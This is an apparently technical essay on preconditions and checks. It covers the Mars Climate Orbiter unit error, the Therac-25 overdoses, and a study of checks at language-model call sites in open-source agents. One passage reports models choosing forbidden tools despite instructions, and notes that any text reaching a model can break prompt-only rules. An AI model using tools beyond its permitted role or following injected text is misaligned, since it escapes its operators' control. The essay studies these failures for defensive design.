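Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built and operated the spacecraft, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA centre in California, navigated it. The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its single, lopsided solar array kept twisting the spacecraft, and the wheels absorbed the twist by building up momentum. Before they reached their limit, the spacecraft fired small thrusters to unload them. Each firing also changed its velocity slightly, and the navigators had to allow for that. The data reached them in three steps:

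1. The spacecraft sent the details of the firing to Earth.
2. A ground program, SM_FORCES (for "small forces"), worked out each thruster's impulse, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote it to a file.
3. JPL's navigation software read the file and updated the estimated trajectory.

The specification required impulses in newton-seconds, but the SM_FORCES software wrote them in pound-force seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons. In Hoare's rule of composition, "every impulse is in newton-seconds" was the middle assertion, which is both the postcondition of SM_FORCES and the precondition of the navigation software. The navigators assumed it was true, which was reasonable given the specification.

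*Angular Momentum Desaturation File* (Ekelund, 1996) specifies the same kind of file for an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor. In one line of its sample data, thruster 1 fires 31 pulses of a tenth of a second each, and the line ends with the impulse of each pulse, `IMPULSE BIT= 0.44000`. The words "Newton seconds" appear in the document but not in the file, which gives the number without a unit. Under failure protection, detection and recovery, the document has only the word "None".

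If a program with the orbiter's fault had written this line, it would have divided the last number by 4.45. The final row below takes the orbiter's launch mass of 629 kilograms and divides the impulse by it:

| | Correct file | File in pound-force seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the file | 0.44000 | 0.09888 |
| Impulse per pulse, as the navigation software reads it | 0.44 N·s | 0.099 N·s |
| Impulse of 31 pulses | 13.64 N·s | 3.07 N·s |
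| Velocity change | 21.7 mm/s | 4.9 mm/s |

The spacecraft's velocity would have changed by 21.7 millimetres per second, but the navigators would have allowed for only 4.9. The direction of the error is easy to get wrong. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for safety training, describes the ground software as "increasing figures by a factor of 4.45", but the software made them smaller.

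### From millimetres per second to 169 kilometres

An error of a few millimetres per second matters because the spacecraft coasts for months afterwards. If nobody corrects a velocity error δv, then after a time t the spacecraft is roughly δv × t away from its estimated position. Errors from repeated firings in the same direction add up:

position error ≈ δv₁t₁ + δv₂t₂ + δv₃t₃ + …

where each t is the time left until arrival. Suppose that each firing changes the velocity by 1 mm/s, the average that You, Graat and colleagues, in *Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter Interplanetary Cruise Navigation*, report for a later Mars orbiter by the middle of its cruise. The faulty file would leave out 0.78 mm/s of it. A single firing 100 days before arrival then puts the estimate wrong by 6.7 kilometres. One firing a week over those 100 days adds up to about 49 kilometres, and one a day to about 340. This simple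 sum ignores gravity, and it ignores the tracking data, which correct part of the error in practice.

The number of firings also mattered on the real flight. The orbiter unloaded its wheels 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. They had assumed that it resembled Mars Global Surveyor, whose solar arrays were symmetrical. The original plan was to flip the orbiter 180 degrees every day to cancel out the effects of sunlight. Engineers later dropped the flip as unnecessary, but the navigators never learned of the decision or its effect on the trajectory.

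The first pass over Mars was the critical one, and the estimates of its lowest altitude fell as the orbiter approached:

| When | Lowest altitude of the first pass |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, 15 September | 226 km |
| Estimates in the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before the engine burn | as low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude considered survivable | 80 km |
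| Reconstruction after the loss, with corrected units | 57 km |

The orbiter reached Mars at an altitude of 57 kilometres, 169 kilometres too low. It either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through and went back into orbit around the Sun.

### Why the format was no protection

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files because they had several format errors and wrong specifications for the data on the spacecraft's orientation. Instead, the contractor emailed the navigators when a firing was taking place, and they estimated its effects themselves. In April 1999 they received correctly formatted files. Within a week it was apparent that the numbers in them underestimated the effects of the firings.

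A schema check would have done no better. In Ekelund's layout, the impulse is a number of up to eight characters with five decimals, and both 0.44000 and 0.09888 fit. A narrower range would not reliably catch the error, because small values can be genuine. The same thruster, fired for a fiftieth of a second instead of a tenth, would deliver about 0.088 newton-seconds. The check can compare a number with its declared limits, but it cannot determine the unit from the number alone, because the unit depends on how the number was produced.

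The same mistake can get through the schema of `generate_image`. Suppose a user asks for a picture to print 300 millimetres wide, and the model writes `"width": 300`. The field is in pixels, and 300 is within its range, so the call matches the schema. The tool returns a picture without an error, but at the requested print size it would have about 25 pixels to the inch and look blocky. The tool's description states the unit, as the orbiter's specification did.

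### Warnings during the flight

The navigators knew from April that something was wrong with the modelling of the firings, but they couldn't measure the problem well. They tracked the orbiter mainly by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which measures velocity only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth. If a thruster pushes at an angle θ to that line, the Doppler data show only a fraction cos θ of the velocity change, which is 9% at 85 degrees and zero at a right angle. Most of the thrust in these firings was perpendicular to the line of sight. It was also perpendicular to the flight path, which is why the error resulted in a lower altitude at Mars.

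The navigators did have some evidence of the error. They calculated the trajectory in three ways, from Doppler data, from distance measurements and from both together, and the Doppler-only solutions consistently put the orbiter closer to Mars than the others did. The team discussed the disagreement by email but did not resolve it. They also did not file a report in JPL's formal anomaly-reporting system, which would have required somebody to follow it up. In the weeks before arrival, one navigator and a team leader were handling the orbiter, and their group was running three missions at once.

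An emergency manoeuvre could still have raised the orbiter's path shortly before arrival. The team discussed it but did not carry it out, because nobody had completed the analysis, tests or procedures for it, and the sequence of commands already running on board left no time to send it and verify the result. The Space Review puts most of the blame on managers, who in its account would not respond to the navigators' concerns until they could "prove the probe was off course". NASA's board instead reports that the navigators did not communicate their concerns effectively and that the spacecraft team did not understand them. On either account, the people who had noticed a discrepancy were expected to prove it, and the measurements they had were the least suited to doing so.

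On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and two days later the cause was known. The specification showed at once which of the two programs was wrong, which counts in favour of written contracts. The episode also supports Garlington's point that a written condition helps only if the right people read it.

### One root cause and eight contributing causes

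NASA's rules at the time defined a root cause as the "first causal action or failure to act" in the chain that policy or individual care could have controlled. A contributing cause was a factor that led to the root cause or made the outcome worse. By these definitions, NASA's board found one root cause, the failure to use metric units in the code of SM_FORCES. The board also listed eight contributing causes, including the undetected error in modelling the firings, the navigators' unfamiliarity with the spacecraft, thin staffing, poor communication, the failure to perform the emergency manoeuvre, and inadequate verification of the ground software.

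Meyer's rule assigns the fault in the same way, since a component that breaks its postcondition has the bug. But the definition is meant to select the earliest link, so it cannot show where a check would have been most useful. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999), Edward Weiler, who headed NASA's space science, said "the problem here was not the error" but the failure of the agency's checks and balances to detect it. The two statements are compatible, because people will sometimes write the wrong unit and a project needs checks to catch the mistake.

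The most obvious missing check was an end-to-end test. The board found no sign that anyone had run one on SM_FORCES, and could not establish whether anyone had verified the ground software independently. Such a test would run a firing with a known velocity change through both programs and compare the result with the known value. A test of SM_FORCES alone can miss the error, because a program that uses pounds throughout gives correct answers in pounds. The board's second report, NASA (2000), notes that tests of the module and of the navigation algorithms both failed to detect the error, although there was evidence of an anomaly. The project had also not classed the module as mission-critical, which would have led to a stricter review. The navigators who would use the file had joined shortly before launch and had not taken part in testing the ground software.

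### Three checks compared

An end-to-end test takes place before launch. Three other checks could have run every time a file arrived.

The sender could have attached a unit to each value. If SM_FORCES had carried "pound-force seconds" through its calculation from the thruster data to the file, the navigation software could have converted the number or rejected it. This would have required a new file format and changes to both programs. In Ekelund's layout the impulse ends in column 79 of an 80-column record, so there was hardly room for a label. The check would have missed the error if a programmer had copied the label from the specification, because a number in pound-force seconds would then have been marked as newton-seconds.

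A model that writes a tool call can make this mistake too, because it writes both the number and the unit label. The schema can even force the mistake. If a `unit` field permits only "px" and the provider uses constrained decoding, every call will contain "px", even when the number is in millimetres. If the field permits pixels, millimetres and inches, the model can label the number correctly, and ordinary code can then convert it.

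The receiver could have tested whether the values were plausible. Impulse divided by pulse length gives the average thrust, and both numbers are in the file. In the sample line, 0.44 divided by 0.10 is 4.4 newtons. The faulty version gives 0.99, less than a quarter of what that thruster produces. A test that allowed a deviation of 30% either way would have rejected the very first file. It needs only a few lines of code and a list of the thrusters' ratings, but the details matter:

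- The limits have to be specific to each thruster. The smaller thrusters in the same sample file produce 0.88 newtons, so a single range of 0.5 to 5 newtons for all of them would let the faulty 0.99 through.
- The ratings must come with a unit that somebody has verified. If the receiver had used a table in pounds, it would have compared 0.99 with 0.99 and found nothing wrong.
- The tolerance decides which errors get through. A thruster model that was wrong by 10% would pass, while a much tighter limit would cause false rejections as the pressure in the fuel tank fell and the thrust with it.

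Meyer's objection to redundant checks is weak here, because the receiver would be using its own information to check whether two fields are consistent. An orchestrator could do the same for the printed picture by dividing the picture's width in pixels by the width of the print, if it had the print width.

Comparing a value with an independent measurement can catch the most errors, including ones no one has thought of. The easiest such comparison was available throughout the flight. The orbiter's software correctly calculated the velocity changes in metric units and transmitted them to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. The board thought that an early comparison of these data with the tracking data might have uncovered the problem. Comparing the orbiter's data with the file would have shown the factor of 4.45 directly, and would have taken little more work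 than lining up two sets of numbers. However, the orbiter's calculations and those in the file were only partly independent. Both relied on the manufacturer's model of thruster performance, so an error in that model would have affected both, much as one oversized value stopped both of Ariane 5's identical units.

Measuring the spacecraft's actual motion avoids this weakness but takes far more work. In a calibration that You and colleagues describe, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, launched in 2005, turned to three perpendicular orientations and fired its thrusters in each, so that every component of the push pointed along the line to Earth in turn. The engineers compared the Doppler data with the wheel speeds and with the values calculated on board. One calibration took about eight hours, and they did two. They also measured the spacecraft's position across the sky, the direction in which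 Doppler data are weakest, by having two tracking stations far apart observe it and then a natural radio source close to it in the sky. This method is accurate to 5 billionths of a radian, or one kilometre at a distance of 200 million kilometres. The team made such measurements about once a week for most of the cruise and up to three times a week near the end. With these data and a better model of the pressure of sunlight, the team could cancel the last two planned course corrections, and its prediction of the altitude at Mars was wrong by only 10 kilometres.

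## Therac-25: software checks in place of hardware interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and three of them died of the effects. No official investigation took place, so *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Unlike Mars Climate Orbiter, where nothing tested the numbers that reached the navigation software, the Therac-25 tested its own setup before firing, but the tests were in the same program as the faults. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had relied on these tests in place of many of the hardware safeguards on earlier machines.

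### One beam and three turntable positions

The machine accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the electrons to a safe concentration. For deeper ones, the electrons struck a target and produced X-rays, which a cone-shaped flattener evened out. The flattener absorbed so much of the X-ray output that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A turntable carried both sets of equipment and rotated the right one into the beam's path. It also had a third position, called field light, where a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would strike. The beam was not supposed to fire while the turntable was in this position.

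The precondition for turning on the beam was that the turntable matched the beam settings. If the beam ran at X-ray strength without the flattener in its path, the patient received far too much radiation. Makers of such machines had traditionally enforced this precondition with electromechanical interlocks, which block the beam unless the equipment is in place.

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation, and 500 rads over the whole body kill about half of those exposed. The overdoses struck small areas:

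| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Scarring and minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months |
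| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April |

AECL traced both Tyler accidents to one software fault and the last Yakima accident to another. Nobody established the causes of the first three accidents, though an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the Hamilton overdose probably had the same cause as the last Yakima accident.

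### A correction made within eight seconds

The operator at Tyler usually typed "x" for the mode because most treatments used X-rays. On both occasions she typed "x" when she wanted "e", for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining fields and saw "beam ready". The screen showed an electron treatment and the turntable was in the electron position, but the beam still had its X-ray settings.

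Several tasks in the program ran at the same time and exchanged information through shared variables. Leveson and Turner explain the fault from AECL's description to the FDA:

1. The keyboard task stored the mode and energy in a two-byte variable. When the cursor reached the bottom line, it set a flag to show that data entry was complete.
2. The data-entry task used one byte of the variable to look up the beam settings. It then began to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
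3. A delay routine ran several times during those seconds. It looked for edits only while a second flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run. After that, it missed any edit.
4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line. The keyboard task updated the variable, and another task used the other byte to move the turntable to the electron position.
5. The data-entry task finished with the magnets, found the completion flag set and handed over to the next phase. It never read the new mode.

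The completion flag showed only that the cursor had once reached the bottom line, so the program could move on while the operator was still editing. As with Meyer's shared queue, a condition changed between the check and the use. The program apparently did not later compare the beam settings with the turntable position.

*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) finds the same weakness through formal analysis of a simplified model of the machine. If the operator chooses a mode, confirms it and fires the beam, the machine produces X-rays only with the flattener in place. Extra presses of the enter key do no harm, but choosing the mode again can break this guarantee. The program thus had an unwritten precondition on how the operator used it, and practised operators were the most likely to violate it. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist,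 had to rehearse before he could type fast enough to reproduce the malfunction at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them that speed mattered.

### A position check skipped on every 256th pass

At Yakima in January 1987, the operator put the turntable in the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back for X-ray treatment, but the beam fired with the mirror still in its path.

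The program did have a check for this. During preparation, a set-up routine ran several hundred times while it waited for other events, and a separate housekeeping task checked the turntable. In simplified form:

```
Set-up routine, on each pass:
    Class3 := Class3 + 1
    if no fault is on record, go on to treatment

Housekeeping task:
    if Class3 is not 0 then
        check the turntable position
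        and record a fault if it is wrong
```

Any nonzero value of the flag `Class3` meant that the position needed checking. The program added 1 to the flag on each pass to keep it above zero. But the variable was a single byte, which holds only 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 gave 0, and the housekeeping task skipped the check on every 256th pass. According to Leveson and Turner, the operator pressed "set" just when the variable was 0. AECL repaired this by storing a fixed nonzero value instead of adding 1.

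On the Therac-25, the number wrapped round to zero without any error when it no longer fit, whereas the processor on Ariane 5 raised an exception. Zero happened to turn the check off. Testing was unlikely to find a fault that depended on this coincidence, and the machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals.

### The same fault in the Therac-20

The fault behind the Tyler accidents also existed in an earlier machine, the Therac-20, where it injured nobody. AECL and a French company, CGR, had built the Therac-20 around an accelerator that already worked without a computer. The computer only added convenience, and the machine kept its mechanical interlocks and independent beam-monitoring circuits. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the Therac-20's routines, apparently without its quality assurance manager's knowledge, and chose to leave out some of the older machine's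 hardware protection.

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, traced blown fuses on the centre's Therac-20 to the same software fault as in the Therac-25. The centre used the machine for teaching. Whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and Borger found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on.

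Each of these trips correctly blocked a dangerous command. But a blown fuse doesn't show what caused it, and for years people treated the trips as a nuisance, so the faulty code stayed in use and ended up in a machine without the protective circuits. An orchestrator that blocks invalid calls without logging the reason can hide a developer's mistakes in the same way, until someone removes the check or reuses the code elsewhere.

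Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that the safety of software depends on the system around it. The Therac-20's code was acceptable only if other equipment would stop a mismatched beam. As with Ariane 4's range limit, nobody carried that condition over to the new machine. AECL's 1983 safety analysis could have exposed this, but it apparently left out software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justification.

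### Forty malfunctions in a day

When the program did detect a problem, it often displayed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention these codes. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to a textbook on system safety, AECL had expected to use the codes only during its own development.

The machine suspended treatment and required a complete reset for serious problems, but for others it only paused, and the operator could press "P" up to five times to continue with the same settings. Pauses were routine, and a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

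At Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P" four times, with the same result each time, until the machine suspended treatment. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. In the first Tyler accident, the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The operator pressed "P" while the patient was getting up from the table to find help. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

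Malfunction 54 meant that the dose had been either too high or too low. The dose display wrongly indicated an underdose because the ion chambers, the sensors that measured the radiation, had received more than they could register and gave a low reading. This was the best information the operator had, and continuing is a sensible response to an underdose.

Leveson and Turner call the user interface "a side issue", and it did not cause the overdoses. At Yakima in 1987, the first firing delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86 before any message appeared. The operator then pressed "P" to proceed, which roughly doubled the dose. Canadian regulators had told AECL in November 1985 to make the machine suspend treatment after such malfunctions. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three, which would still have allowed the operator to press "P" once.

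### What a rejected call should report

An operator who sees "Malfunction 54" cannot tell which condition failed, whether the machine has already fired or whether trying again is safe. A useful error message covers all three. If `generate_image` receives the identifier of a deleted picture, the tool could report that `img_7f3a` no longer exists, that nothing was drawn or charged, and that the call will keep failing until someone uploads a new picture. Reporting whether the call had any effect matters most for tools that change something. The operators at Yakima and Tyler fired twice, and a model that repeats a payment that returned an error may likewise pay twice.

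AECL's final corrections replaced the error codes with meaningful messages. They also made every malfunction in dose measurement suspend treatment, so the operator had to enter all the settings again. This follows Leveson's recommendation that reaching a safe state should be easy and doing something hazardous should be hard. An orchestrator can apply it by refusing to repeat a rejected call unchanged, at least until it has confirmed that the first call had no effect.

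Such strictness only works if false alarms are rare. If each of 40 stops in a day had forced the staff to re-enter a treatment, they would probably have looked for a way around the rule. Besides blocking valid calls, false rejections lead callers to disregard correct ones.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory that lets a language model run a machine for coating X-ray mirrors. Every tool that changes something reports success as soon as the control program accepts the request. If an interlock then refuses the action, the refusal appears only in a separate event log. In one case, the control program accepted a command with arguments in the wrong form, discarded it and logged nothing, so the caller treated a power supply as on when it was off. The remedy is to follow each command with a second call that reads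 the machine's state. After a lost connection, the software repeats only read commands, because a command that changes something may already have run.

### When a second check is worth its complexity

The Therac-25 accidents support part of Meyer's objection to redundant checks. The `Class3` fault was in the checking code, and more checks in the same style, using the same shared variables, would have created more places for such mistakes. Leveson believes that many errors in working software, perhaps most, are in its error-handling routines. An added check can also create false confidence. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch, improved how the machine detected the turntable's position and claimed that safety had increased by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient at Yakima developed burns three months later, the staff ruled out an overdose partly because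 of that claim.

But at a meeting in 1986, AECL also used the word "redundant" for a different kind of check, an interlock that a clinic in Vancouver had added to test the current of the electron gun. The users disagreed. The interlock took its information from the equipment rather than from the program's variables, so a wrong variable could not affect its result. Similarly, in September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended a separate sensor for the turntable's position. AECL announced one only in February 1987, after the sixth accident.

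That month the FDA concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. It required a hardware interlock on the turntable and had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment until the corrections were complete. Judged by what each one reads, the old and new checks would have dealt with the two faults as follows:

| Check | What it reads | X-ray beam with the turntable in the electron position (Tyler) | Turntable in the field-light position (Yakima, 1987) |
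|---|---|---|---|
| Original software checks | Shared variables | Pass | Skipped on one pass in 256 |
| Separate position sensor and interlock | The turntable's actual position | Pass, because the position fits the mode on the screen | Stop the beam |
| Interlock with the bending magnet | The magnet, and the equipment in the beam's path | Should stop the beam | Should stop the beam |
| Single-pulse shutdown circuit | The ion chambers, at every pulse | Stops the beam after one pulse | Doubtful, because this position has no ion chamber |

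A separate sensor is therefore not enough if it measures the wrong thing. At Tyler, the turntable was in the correct position for the mode the operator chose, so only comparing that position with the beam could reveal the error. The shutdown circuit catches more kinds of error because it measures the radiation, but the patient still receives one pulse before it acts, and it depends on a sensor being in the right place.

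The value of a second check can be written as a product:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If both checks rely on the same wrong value, the last factor is close to 1 and the second check adds almost nothing, as with Ariane 5's identical units. Radpour (2026) likewise argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that even an imperfect AI auditor of human work reduces risk if its errors are uncorrelated with people's. Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL arrived at its five orders of magnitude by multiplying the failure probability of a switch, about 1 in 100,000, with those of other interlocks. That calculation assumes the failures are independent and leaves out the software, which could skip the position check however reliable the switches were.

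A check can also lose its independence without being changed itself. The Therac-25 compared the values the operator had set by hand in the treatment room with those typed at the console, and displayed "verified" if they matched. When operators complained that typing took too long, AECL let them copy the treatment data by pressing return. The machine then compared each copied value with the value it was copied from. The same happens when an orchestrator asks a model to confirm its own arguments and the model copies them from its earlier call.

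A later safety review, in which an outside consultant inspected the Therac-25's most critical code, offers a practical answer to Meyer's question. AECL added no hardware interlocks for functions that seemed straightforward. The consultant found no incorrect path through the code for beam scanning and energy selection, but could not be confident that none existed because the code was too complex. A malfunction there could do serious harm, so AECL fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Leveson and Turner doubt that any part of this program was straightforward, but the rule is sound. A second check is worth its complexity where an error would do serious harm and nobody can show that the caller always meets the precondition. Nobody can show this for a language model, so whether its calls need a second check depends on the possible harm.

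Meyer's concern about complexity is still a reason to keep the check simple. An interlock that reads one quantity and can only stop the beam adds little that can go wrong. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on agents at a US X-ray facility, advises never relying on the agent for physical safety. To avoid needless duplication, it recommends writing limits into the tool unless the firmware or control library already enforces them. At Penkov's laboratory, the control program applies the same interlocks to the agent's commands as to those from the operator's panel, but nobody has deliberately tried to break this protection.

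The interlocks there protect the machine but don't check the quality of the mirror, so a recipe can pass every check and still produce a bad mirror. In the first mirror that Penkov and colleagues scored, the thickness of the repeating pair of layers was off by 20%, against a limit of 3%. They learned this from X-ray measurements, which people entered into records that the agent could not alter. After two rounds of correction based on such measurements, the error was 0.79%.

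## What forty open-source agents check and fail to check

Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. At 82% of these places, the program runs checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% satisfy every condition that their task requires. Someone reviewing the code could therefore see many checks and wrongly conclude that the agent is safe, as operators of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine did because it had many safety mechanisms.

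The 40 systems contain 13.4 million lines of code in four programming languages. They include coding agents such as Codex and Gemini CLI, programs that operate a web browser, research and personal assistants, and agents for finance and security testing. Each has more than 5,000 stars on GitHub. The selection leaves out plain chatbots, demonstrations and frameworks that contain no concrete agent.

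At each call site, the program (the client) builds a request, calls a model (the supplier) and acts on the reply. If the reply is a tool call, that call must also meet the tool's preconditions.

### A missing check leaves no trace

A reader can list the checks in a program but can't tell from the code alone whether a missing check was forgotten or unnecessary. That requires knowing what the program should do. Tools that infer a specification from code recover only what the code does, so they record an omission as intended behaviour. *VulInstruct* (2025), a method for finding security flaws, starts from the same observation that a missing check can be recognised as a flaw only after someone has stated the expected behaviour.

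Some tools find missing checks without a specification. *A Survey of Prevent and Detect Access Control Vulnerabilities* (2023) describes RoleCast, which looks for sensitive operations in a web application that lack a check most similar operations have. It can find an occasional omission, but not a check that every programmer on the project left out. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, sorted 1,268 posts and code snippets about faulty agents into categories that include missing guard conditions and replies that do not fit the program's parser. But people report only the bugs they notice, so silent failures may never appear in such posts.

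Weng and colleagues therefore needed a reference that did not come from the code. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do the analysis in four separate roles, each with access only to what it needed:

1. A specification agent reads the call site and describes what the call must achieve, what its inputs are and how the program uses the result. Every statement must remain true if somebody replaced the current prompt, parser and checks.
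2. A derivation agent receives only that description. It works out how the call could fail and proposes constraints that would prevent the failures. A constraint stays in the expected contract only if a concrete failure could occur without it, it rejects no legitimate behaviour, and the other constraints do not already imply it.
3. An extraction agent receives the code but not the expected contract, and lists the constraints that the program implements, with the file and line of each.
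4. A comparison agent matches the two contracts and gives each expected constraint a verdict.

Suppose an agent is described as drawing a picture in the style of an image the user has uploaded. The derivation agent might require that `reference_image` identify one of this user's uploads. If the code checks this for new uploads but not for images from earlier conversations, the verdict is "partial", because the check covers only some cases. A constraint can also be satisfied, missing, misplaced (enforced too late or too weakly) or conflicting (the program permits what the constraint forbids). Every verdict except "satisfied" counts as a gap.

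Separate evidence supports keeping the code away from the derivation agent. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models the description of a programming problem and a solution that might be wrong, and asked for a formal specification. A faithful specification should reject a wrong solution, but some of the generated ones accepted it, either because they were too weak or because they had copied the faulty behaviour. More elaborate prompting did not fully fix this, even when the model first had to reason from the description alone.

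The same result is a reason to worry about the specification agent, which does read the code. Reviewers without access to the code flagged 48 of its descriptions as containing implementation details. Excluding those descriptions changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. Such a leak would also tend to make the expected contract resemble the code, which would lead to missed gaps rather than false ones.

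### What the 17,428 human judgments show

Three of the study's authors reviewed the output of the four agents and of the earlier steps that located the call sites. They reviewed random samples from the two largest steps and every item from the rest. Two judged each item independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. Altogether they made 17,428 judgments.

The study reports their agreement mainly as Gwet's AC1, which ranges from 0.91 to 0.99. The more familiar measure, Cohen's κ, is much lower for some steps:

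| What the reviewers judged | Items | AC1 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a candidate is a real call to a model | 1,226 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Whether a specification is faithful to the code | 537 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Whether a specification is free of implementation details | 537 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Whether an expected constraint is necessary, not too strict, and in the right phase and strength | 2,438 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
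| Whether an implemented constraint matches the code | 1,474 (sample) | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Whether the comparison's verdict is right | 4,046 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Both measures have the form (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. They estimate pₑ differently. Suppose two reviewers each accept 96 of 100 items, and they agree on 94 acceptances and 2 rejections. Then pₐ is 0.96.

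- For κ, pₑ = 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.923, which gives κ = 0.48.
- For AC1, pₑ = 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.077, which gives AC1 = 0.96.

When nearly every item is correct, κ counts most of the agreement as chance. This is a known problem, and *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also adds an adjusted measure because its labels are mostly "correct". But the low κ in the example still reflects real disagreement, because of the four items that one reviewer rejected, the other rejected only two. The values of 0.33 and 0.60 in the table suggest that the reviewers accepted most of the specifications and expected constraints but often disagreed about which few were faulty. They hardly disagreed about the verdicts. The expected contract is therefore less certain than the comparison with it.

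The reviewers were also judging answers that a model had already given. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment on how this affects people, in which 410 annotators labelled quotations by theme. Those who saw a model's suggestions strongly tended to adopt them, and the model then scored better against the resulting labels. That task was subjective and the annotators were crowdworkers, whereas the reviewers in the call-site study could often look up the cited lines of code. The model's suggestion could have influenced them most when they judged whether an expected constraint was necessary, because they had no such lines to consult.

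### Three levels of assurance

Two programs can have the same constraint and enforce it with very different strength. Weng and colleagues distinguish three levels, shown here for the rule that a reference image must be one of the user's own uploads:

| Level | What the program does | In the image tool | Who can break the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | States it to the model and never tests it | The instructions say to use only the user's uploads | The model by mistake, or anyone whose text reaches the model |
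| Code-checked | Tests it and rejects or repairs a violation | The orchestrator compares the identifier with the list of uploads | The programmer, through a bug in the check |
| Capability-bound | Gives the model no means of violating it | The orchestrator fills in the identifier itself | Nobody |

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared the lowest level with the highest. Three models each received 200 requests that tempted them to use a tool outside their role. The instructions named the permitted tools and forbade all others, but the models still chose a forbidden one in 4.0%, 11.5% and 37.0% of cases. When a program between the model and the tools removed the forbidden ones from the list, the rate was zero, and the design guarantees this for any model. The other rates are weaker evidence about current agents, because two of the models were small and older, and the test did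 not let any model decline to pick a tool.

Models may also follow prompt-only rules less reliably during a long task. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested formatting rules and found that models kept following instructions to include something but began to break instructions to leave something out. Many safety rules likewise tell a model what not to do.

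Hiding a tool from the model makes a constraint capability-bound, the top level, only if the dispatcher (the code that starts the tools) also blocks that tool. A model can write the name of a tool it was never offered, and the tool will still run if the dispatcher looks the name up in the full catalogue. Uppala's program therefore checks permission again when a call arrives.

### What the replies decide and what the programs enforce

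A weak constraint matters more if the program acts on the reply. The 496 call sites produce 917 distinct outputs, and 48% of these either determine which operation comes next or are run as code. No person sees 73% of these outputs before they take effect, because only the program or another model uses them.

Many of these deciding outputs are free text rather than a choice from a fixed list. STORM, which writes encyclopaedia-style articles, prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and to begin its reply with "Yes" or "No". The code tests only whether the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model answers with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer.

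The programs enforce 78% of their 5,017 constraints, either by checking them in code or by limiting what the model can do. Nearly all the unenforced constraints are in the prompt, where 67% of the constraints are only requests to the model. Some of these can only be requests, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but 268 concern form, which code can always test. In TradingAgents, a financial system, the prompt specifies at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. *ContextCov* (2026) offers one way to enforce such instructions, by translating the instruction files that developers write for coding agents into executable checks.

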